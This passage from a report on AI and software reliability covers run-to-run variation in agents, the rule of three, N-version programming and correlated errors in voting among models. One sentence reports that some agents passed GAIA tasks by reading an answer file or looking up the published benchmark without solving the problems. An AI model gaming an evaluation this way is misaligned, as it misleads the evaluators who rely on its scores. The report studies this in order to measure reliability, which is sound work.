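The latest models the Princeton team tested date from spring 2026, and the team tried each with only one set of supporting software per benchmark. Later studies of stronger models find similar variation between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), published in November, tests coding agents on engineering tasks in software they haven't seen before and gives part marks for incomplete work. In its tests, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with only nine for Opus 5.5. A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best would do better with Opus 5.5, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

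Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest swings between runs of the same task, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. But its score on the whole benchmark was the most stable of any model's, varying by only about 0.4 points. The swings on different tasks cancel out. If 100 tasks vary independently, their average varies a tenth as much as a typical task.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same effect in an experiment that repeated 50 tasks for which a benchmark had already recorded a score. The results varied on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. Repeats tended to be worse than the recorded successes and better than the recorded failures. The average over all tasks hardly changed, so a reader who saw only the averages would have concluded that the agents were stable.

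This kind of variation also occurs on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions correctly across repeated tries to pass a group, the same five models passed an average of 85.8% of the groups. The best model, which Faisal (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, passed 92.4%.

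These figures also imply that the errors are partly concentrated in certain groups. Four questions with at least two tries each make at least eight answers. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get eight answers in a row right only 78% of the time, and a longer run less often. The real figure is higher than 78%. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A firm that uses these models only for text would avoid most, but not all, of the failures.

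### What a clean record proves

All these studies measure failures that happen often enough to be counted. Many uses of AI require failures to be so rare that a test may never produce one, and we then have to ask what we can conclude from a perfect record.

Suppose an agent passes n independent tests without a failure. If its failure probability is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make a clean record a one-in-twenty event:

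(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 1% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero.

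Under this rule, a small benchmark can establish little. The Princeton team used 26 airline tasks. If an agent passed all of them, the exact upper bound on its failure rate would be 10.9%, so it could still fail about one request in nine. Running each task five times gives 130 results, but not 130 independent tests. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates the variation between runs of one task from the differences between tasks. A tester can learn more about those 26 tasks by repeating them, but needs new tasks to find out whether the agent would fail on others.

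A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tests with no failures or 4,700 with one. If the engineers fix the fault, they have a new version of the system, and strictly speaking the count of tests has to restart from zero.

For systems that run continuously, the same rule applies to hours instead of tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without failure | Time for one copy running day and night |
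|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| One per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The last row is the standard for catastrophic failures in aircraft. A system at exactly that rate would fail once every billion hours on average, and even one billion hours is about 114,000 years.

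### The origins of the argument

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli described this difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, 3 billion hours of testing would take 34 years, and a failure in any copy would break the failure-free record. Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which use the falling rate of failures during debugging to estimate the rate that remains, but concluded that these models don't remove the need for enormous amounts of testing.

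In the same year Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using probability as a measure of belief. Suppose an observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then watches a system run for t hours without a failure. The probability she should give to its surviving another u hours is

t / (t + u)

If u equals t, this is a half, so after a year without failure she should give even odds that the system will last another year. The probability that it will last another billion hours is about one in 114,000.

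Someone who already has good reasons to expect a low failure rate can justifiably be more confident, and understanding how a system works may provide them. But Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any evidence then available could close a gap this large.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate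 to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so testers can measure those rates for a fleet far sooner than its death rate. This report covers the actual road record of driverless cars later, with the dispute over their use.

This arithmetic does not depend on machine learning. Butler and Finelli were writing about hand-written software, so a critic who uses their argument against a neural network has to accept that it applies equally to conventional flight software. The remaining dispute is about what other evidence is available for each kind of system. The argument also does not apply to uses where more failures are acceptable. A warehouse that accepts one wrongly sorted parcel in 1,000 needs 3,000 correctly sorted parcels to support the claim that its system meets that standard, which may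 take only a morning.

### What a test result takes for granted

Simulation can often shorten the wait, because software can run faster than real time. A firm could have its refund agent deal with 3 million simulated customers in a few weeks. If none of those conversations went wrong, the rule of three would give a failure rate below one in a million, but this figure would rest on assumptions that the number of tests can't justify.

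The test inputs must occur in the same proportions as in real use. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones. A test that contains equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 10.5%. If only a tenth of real requests are hard, the rate in use is 2.9%. A tester who knows the real proportions can correct for the difference, but not for a kind of request that nobody thought to simulate.

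Humanity's First Exam is deliberately unrepresentative. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the exam better at finding weaknesses, but means a 3% error rate on it is not an estimate of how often a model gets easy questions wrong in everyday use.

The tester also needs a correct way to judge success. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the marking scheme. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on these than on the full set, because agents had lost marks for correct answers on the faulty tasks.

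Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous because they hide failures. If a judge misses half of all failures, a clean record of n tests supports a bound of only 6/n on the failure rate. The Princeton team also found that its agents could sometimes get the answers to GAIA without solving the problems. The correct answer was in a file stored in a folder the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites that had published the whole benchmark. The team closed these routes before producing its final results.

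People who mark honestly may still disagree about what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is unsound. They also count a case as a success if the system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. A firm that looks only at final answers would get a different failure rate from the same records.

Finally, the future has to resemble the past. Customers change what they ask, and fraudsters change their methods once they learn what works. The system changes too. Pan and colleagues write that evidence about reliability expires when the model, its documents or its tools change, and that developers must then retest whatever the change affects.

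It is fairly easy to tell what a change affects when the change is confined to one part of an ordinary program. It is much harder with a neural network, because retraining can adjust every weight. Suppose the firm's refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and the firm installs a new model every week. If each version must be judged only on its own record, that record covers at most 7,000 requests, and the best bound it can support is about one failure in 2,300. Ten years without a failure would not improve that bound unless the firm could show that the old versions' records still apply to the new one.

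## Redundancy and the problem of shared errors

When engineers can't make one component reliable enough, or can't test it for long enough to find out, they often install several that do the same job. How much this helps depends on how often the components fail together.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three image classifiers inspect each bottle on a production line, and the line rejects a bottle if at least two of them report a crack. Each classifier is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. The vote goes wrong if all three are wrong, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the one that is right, each with probability p²(1 − p), so

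P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each classifier is wrong 10% of the time, this gives 0.03 − 0.002, or 2.8%. Voting helps only if the classifiers are right more than half the time. If each were wrong 60% of the time, the vote would be wrong about 65% of the time.

Now suppose the classifiers share a camera, and dirt on its lens makes all three fail together 3% of the time. Each is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so the other 7 percentage points must come from the 97% of occasions when the lens is clean. On those occasions each classifier has an error rate of q = 0.07 ÷ 0.97, or 7.2%, and

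P(vote fails) = 0.03 + 0.97 × (3q² − 2q³) = 0.044

Dirt on the lens is a common-cause failure, which makes several redundant components fail at once because they share a weakness. In this example, it causes less than a third of each classifier's errors but about two-thirds of the errors in their combined vote.

| Number of voters | Vote fails, independent errors | Vote fails, 3% shared cause | Vote fails, identical copies |
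|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.02% | 10% |

Adding voters never brings the failure rate below 3% while the lens is dirty that often. The last column shows copies of one classifier running the same software with the same seed. They always agree, so the vote gives the same answer as a single copy would.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

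Identical copies work well for parts that wear out, because two light bulbs rarely burn out in the same minute, but they don't protect against a fault in a program, because every copy contains it. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a vote among the programs' outputs determines the result.

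John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Such programs were already in use. The Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, and it disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Two programs are enough when there is a safe state to fall back on, but if both make the same mistake, their outputs match and the fallback isn't triggered.

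For the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

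Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, about 127 such inputs would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

In one pair, a program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 of a million tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together on about two tests, but they failed together on 325.

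About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the result in borderline cases after rounding. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

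Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracies. The original conclusion was fairly cautious. Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had studied one small program. They said that voting might provide less reliability than the independence formula predicts, not that it was useless, and that people should wait for more evidence before using it where lives depend on it.

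### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never meet can produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

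P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average probability that a single program fails. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the probability that two programs fail together is higher than p².

Suppose every program handles 98% of inputs correctly, but the other 2% are hard, and half of all programs fail on each of them. A program chosen at random then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs, but they actually do so on 2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5%, which is fifty times as many. A majority vote among three programs, or among 99, is wrong on half of the hard inputs, which is 1% of all inputs, so it is no better than one program.

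Adding voters helps on inputs that fewer than half of the programs get wrong and hurts on inputs that more than half get wrong. Even when voting helps, it can help much less than expected. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would fail less than once in a billion runs, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

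Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to programs developed by different methods and found that this diversity makes joint failures less likely. If the inputs that one method handles badly are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together even less often than independence predicts. Fog, for instance, blinds a camera but has little effect on radar. A second team using the same method as the first does not provide this advantage.

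### The experiment repeated with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
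| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which several should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which several did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The most common mistake again involved geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and among agents from several companies.

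Ron and colleagues then tested voting with every possible set of three of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. They conclude that the technique is useful in practice.

The figures fit a simple explanation, in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A program picked at random then has a 37.5% chance of containing the shared mistake, and a trio picked at random has a 31% chance of containing it at least twice, which is enough for the mistake to win the vote. So voting gave almost complete protection against the one very bad program, whose failures were mostly its own, but very little against the shared mistake, a difference the averages don't show. In this experiment a developer would have done better to use OpenAI's Codex alone, since none of its accepted programs failed,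 but she could not have known this before the million tests.

### Polling language models

A language model makes redundancy cheap, because it can answer the same question many times. At a temperature above zero the runs differ, and a program can pick the most common final answer. This method, called self-consistency, is standard for AI systems in mathematics competitions, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026). The paper estimates how many independent votes N attempts are worth:

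N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to only 3.3. The paper also found that assigning each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, did not help.

Another approach is to poll different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different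 companies and had different designs.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably cluster on them too. But clustering affects a vote in the same way whatever its cause. A correct answer with 30% of the votes could still win if the wrong votes were scattered over nine options, but it often loses when they cluster.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each choose a model at random to rank applicants, and each interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With real models, around 20% got none. Applying to many employers therefore protects an applicant against one employer's mistake much less than it would if the rankings were independent.

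The same problem affects systems in which one model checks another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more pairs of models agree than would be expected by chance given their accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. They also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

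*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random errors from shared ones more clearly. It asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. When each model's average error on a question was subtracted, the errors that remained in its repeated answers were almost perfectly independent. But the average errors were strongly correlated between models, at 0.64 to 0.67 by the measures least affected by extreme values. Repeating the question therefore removed the random error, but much of the remaining error persisted even across different models.

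*Hidden Clones* (2026) warns that a large family of closely related models may be worth only about one vote, and proposes voting by family. This would prevent one company's models from outvoting everyone else's, but it would not remove mistakes shared across families. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

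*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 frontier models, gives a formula for the error rate that would remain with infinitely many voters:

floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) / √ρ)

If each model has error rate α, the error rate of a majority vote cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(α)/√ρ), however many models vote. Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The formula assumes that a model fails on a question when a hidden score, partly shared with the other models, passes a threshold, and ρ is the correlation between these scores. If α is 10% and ρ is 0.5, the floor is 3.5%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same kind of limit and notes that perfectly correlated models gain nothing from voting.

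Results on real tasks vary. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting could not identify which one. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, and models that failed on the same question did choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weaker models' votes also counted as much as the best model's, which must explain part of the shortfall. By contrast, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that committees of different models had errors independent enough for voting to work.

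### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result from voting so far used a single small model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has essentially no chance of completing them all without an error.

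The system handled each move as a separate request. It sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move. If an answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

This is because every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image in which the wrong one does. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and k is 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves. The chance of even one mistake in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1%, and the actual run had none.

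Several features of the task made this possible. The prompt contained the position of every disc and a strategy that determined the next move, so the model never had to plan. Each move had exactly one right answer in a fixed format, which let a program count votes by exact match. The moves were all similar and easy, and the right answer was more likely than any wrong one.

Above all, the errors varied from run to run. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. They also discarded very long or badly formatted answers as signs of confusion, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

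One move came closer to failing and needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model had read a list of discs from the wrong end, and so tried to put disc 13 on top of disc 2. If that misreading had been more common than the correct reading, further votes would only have confirmed it.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can solve this puzzle. They chose it to test long chains of steps, and they leave open how many important tasks can be divided this way. Deciding whether a customer deserves a refund, for example, may involve a judgment that checking for an exact match can't settle.

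### When seeding and voting conflict

Voting among repeated runs of a model helps only if the answers can vary, and reproducible text generation removes that variation. With batch-invariant software, a hundred runs give the same answer at temperature zero, or at higher temperatures if every run uses the same seed. The firm pays for all hundred runs, but voting among them is no more reliable than using one.

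If each run uses a different recorded seed, as in the earlier example of the tester with 1,000 samples, the votes can differ and an investigator can still repeat the whole poll exactly.

Variation between runs still can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Of the two refund agents compared earlier, one has a 5% chance of failing on any request, and a majority vote among three independent runs would cut its failure rate to 0.7%. The other fails on every Welsh request, so its failure rate would stay at 5% however many times it ran.

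Voting can also make an intermittent error nearly constant. If an agent approves a certain invalid refund six times out of ten, a majority vote among 101 independent runs will approve it about 98% of the time.

For agents, the vote must also come before the action. If three runs each send the customer a refund before their outputs are compared, the customer gets three refunds.

### How much credit diversity deserves

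Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the failure rates of a main system and its backup, because there is no feasible way to validate the assumption that the two fail independently. A developer might argue in a safety case that each system fails once in 10,000 demands, so both will fail together only once in 100 million. To confirm this by testing, she would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure. She would need just as many to test the pair as a single system, so assuming independence does not reduce the testing required.

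In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make the same objection to N-version programming and add that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Pan and colleagues extend the objection to AI agents. Agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their individual reliabilities gives the wrong combined reliability.

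Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They mention an accident in which a pedestrian was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and doubt that any test set would have included such a case. Two perception systems with different designs and training data could both misread it. Such cases also don't seem to become rarer as developers collect more of them.

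Bloomfield and Rushby still have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems without them, and they think testing can support modest confidence in independence. But they dispute that anyone can say how much a particular system benefits. The results from the trios of AI-written programs support them. More than two-thirds of the trios never failed in a million tests, while others failed 419 times, and no one could have reliably told the two groups apart in advance from the languages or companies involved.

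The three layers of protection in a nuclear power station use diversity without requiring this number. Engineers build the control system, the limitation system (which brings the plant back into range if it strays) and the shutdown system with care, but only the shutdown system has to meet the failure rate promised in the safety case.

Suppose the plant strays from its normal range ten times a year, the limitation system brings it back nine times, and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. The shutdown system then has to act once a year, and the expected time to a dangerous failure is 10,000 years. If the limitation system shares a weakness with the control system and corrects nothing, the shutdown system has to act ten times a year, and the expected time falls to 1,000 years. Engineers can calculate this figure without assuming that the control and limitation systems fail independently,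 but they have to show that the shutdown system still fails only once in 10,000 demands in the difficult situations that reach it.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same arrangement for self-driving cars.

| Layer | Nuclear power station | Self-driving car | What the safety case needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Control system | Main AI driving system | Good everyday performance |
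| Early correction | Limitation system | A different AI system, concerned only with safety | Fewer emergencies |
| Last resort | Shutdown system | Emergency functions without machine learning | The promised failure rate |

The second AI system could have its own sensors and a simpler task. The main system has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, but the second could treat both as unidentified objects and keep well clear. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it is hard to prove that the simpler system is more trustworthy, and that differences between the two systems' models of the road can lead to false alarms.

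Merging the two pictures has its own risks. The software in the Uber car described earlier prioritized one sensor's interpretation and then another's, which was one reason its classification of the pedestrian kept changing. The car had three kinds of sensor (cameras, radar and lidar), but the method of combining them was a single point of failure.

The claim that a second AI system reduces emergencies is also much easier to test than a claim of independence. If the emergency brakes operate once every 100 hours without the second system and once every 1,000 hours with it, a few thousand hours of driving will show the difference.

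## Opacity and what interpretability adds

Seeds, guards, tests and votes all work even when nobody can explain the system. What an explanation would add depends partly on why nobody has one.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why. In 2016, Jenna Burrell described three obstacles to getting an answer. The bank may keep its scoring method secret, perhaps to stop applicants from gaming it. It may publish the method, but the applicant may lack the training to read it. Or the method may be a neural network with so many weights that even the engineers who trained it cannot follow how an application leads to a refusal.

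| Remedy | Secrecy | Lack of expertise | Scale of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Removes it | No effect | No effect |
| Training for users | No effect | Reduces it | Little effect |
| A simpler model | No effect | Reduces it | Removes it |
| Explanations made afterwards | Reduce it slightly | Reduce it | Summarise the computation without simplifying it |
| Study of the network's internal parts | No effect | No effect | Reduces it |

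A court could order the bank to hand over every weight in its model, but the applicant's expert would understand the model no better than the bank's expert does. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that time makes this worse. If a developer retrains a model every few weeks, each version may be obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it.

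Philosophers usually start from a stricter idea of opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. A proof is opaque to a student who has skipped a page, but not essentially, because she can go back and read it. Humphreys had in mind large computer simulations, which have too many steps for any human to check them all.

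By that standard almost every modern program is essentially opaque to everyone, because nobody can follow billions of operations. Programmers still explain what their programs do, by leaving out most of the operations. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the temperature in it. A complete record of a network's calculations has the same drawback. An engineer who replays an agent's run from its log can see what happened at every step, but she may not learn why.

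### Why very low failure rates call for understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby give the best argument that opacity matters in its own right. If an observer knows only that a system has run for n hours without a failure, the odds that it will run for another n hours without one are only even, as the testing arithmetic showed. Aircraft engineers know much more, because they have examined the requirements, the design and the code. This gives them reason to think that the software contains no dangerous faults at all.

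Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show how such confidence leads to a prediction. Let c be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and let q be the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have some. Then

P(no failure in n flights) = c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. If c is 95%, the chance of never seeing a failure is at least 95%, however many flights the aircraft make.

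Nobody knows q, so a cautious assessor uses whichever value gives the worst prediction. This is conservative Bayesian inference. After k flights without a failure, the chance of m more is

[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ᵏ]

The prediction is lowest when q is neither large nor tiny. If q were large, a faulty system would probably have failed during the tests, and if q were tiny, it would probably survive the next m flights as well. With c at 95% and m ten times k, the lowest prediction is 96%, which occurs when a faulty system would have had a 78% chance of passing the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that, given 95% prior confidence that the system has no faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. Without that confidence, the chance of another 10n would be one in eleven.

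*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general problem, in which the assessor may have confidence that the failure rate is low rather than zero. The difference is important, as the table shows by giving the worst-case chance of no failure for a system that has already handled 10,000 demands correctly.

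| Further demands | No prior information | 95% sure it has no faults | 95% sure it fails at most once per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 96.4% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 95.3% | 35% |

In the third column, almost all the confidence comes from the prior judgement, and the tests add less than four percentage points even in the top row. If the engineers have overrated their own inspection, they will not find out from 10,000 successful demands.

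An aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights, while flight tests before certification might provide about a thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how certification can still work through a process they call bootstrapping. In its first year, a new system might run for 100,000 hours across a small fleet. Given the prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to justify that, and a first year without failures then justifies more hours on more aircraft in the second. Early passengers run a somewhat higher risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable because the risk is tolerable from the start. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping from tests and accumulated experience alone but, by Bloomfield and Rushby's account, accepts it when there is good prior confidence.

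We lack this confidence in learned systems. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), nobody can expect self-driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex job. That rules out the table's third column and leaves the fourth at best.

But opacity is only part of the reason. The traffic-sign network described earlier misread 4% of German signs, and an engineer who understood it perfectly would know it has faults. Opacity matters because it removes the usual grounds for believing even that the failure rate is low. An engineer who can read a braking program can argue that it covers every speed the car can reach, but can't make a comparable argument about pedestrians from the weights of a vision network.

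Prior confidence can also come from evidence other than an understanding of the design, such as successful operation elsewhere and the quality of the development team, both of which Salako and Muhammad list. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry evidence from an old version of a vehicle's software over to a new one, if the assessor can justify believing that the change was an improvement. Assessors can use these kinds of evidence for an opaque system, though each depends on its own assumptions. Salako and Muhammad warn that even small departures from the assumption that failures are independent can change the results considerably.

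### Medicine that works for unknown reasons

Medicine provides strong evidence that people can rely on things they can't explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, though nobody is sure why it works. They rely on it because they have seen the results, as doctors once did with aspirin.

Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove the whole breast, the chest muscle beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes because, in theory, removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. Researchers had theoretical reasons to think that large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A would prevent lung cancer. In an American trial of people at high risk, those who took the supplements got more cancer than those who didn't, and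 the researchers stopped it early.

Defenders of opaque medical software conclude that hospitals should demand trials before explanations. If an opaque program misses fewer tumours than an explainable one, a hospital that chooses the explainable one will miss tumours it could have found.

This argument is strong at the failure rates that medicine accepts. By the rule of three, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect can rule out a rate above one in 1,000. It provides almost no evidence about rates near one in a billion, which Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is about. Doctors also test lithium patients' blood regularly, because the effective dose is close to the poisonous one. In the terms used earlier, lithium is an opaque treatment with a behavioural bound.

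A case from the 1990s shows that explanations can reveal problems that trials can't. Researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern and decided that the network was too dangerous to use.

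The rule was an accurate prediction, given the care that patients were receiving. It would have been disastrous only if the hospital had used it to decide who could be sent home. Reading the rule was enough to reveal this problem in a few seconds. A defender of testing can fairly say that the hospital should have tested the program for that decision, which would also have revealed the problem, but only through the deaths of people with asthma.

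### Reliabilism

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends a general version of the medical argument, which he calls computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an early statement of the position, gives the example of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer, and he doesn't need a theory of arithmetic. In the same way, a scientist can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing inside it.

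She does need evidence that the algorithm is reliable. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, accept three kinds: that it performs well technically, that it uses established scientific knowledge, and that it has survived debate among scientists. They cite BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team became more cautious about who should take it.

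The example fits their theory less well than it seems to. Doctors came to accept baricitinib for COVID-19 after randomised trials of the drug. Those trials justify confidence in this suggestion, and would do so even if all the system's other suggestions had been useless.

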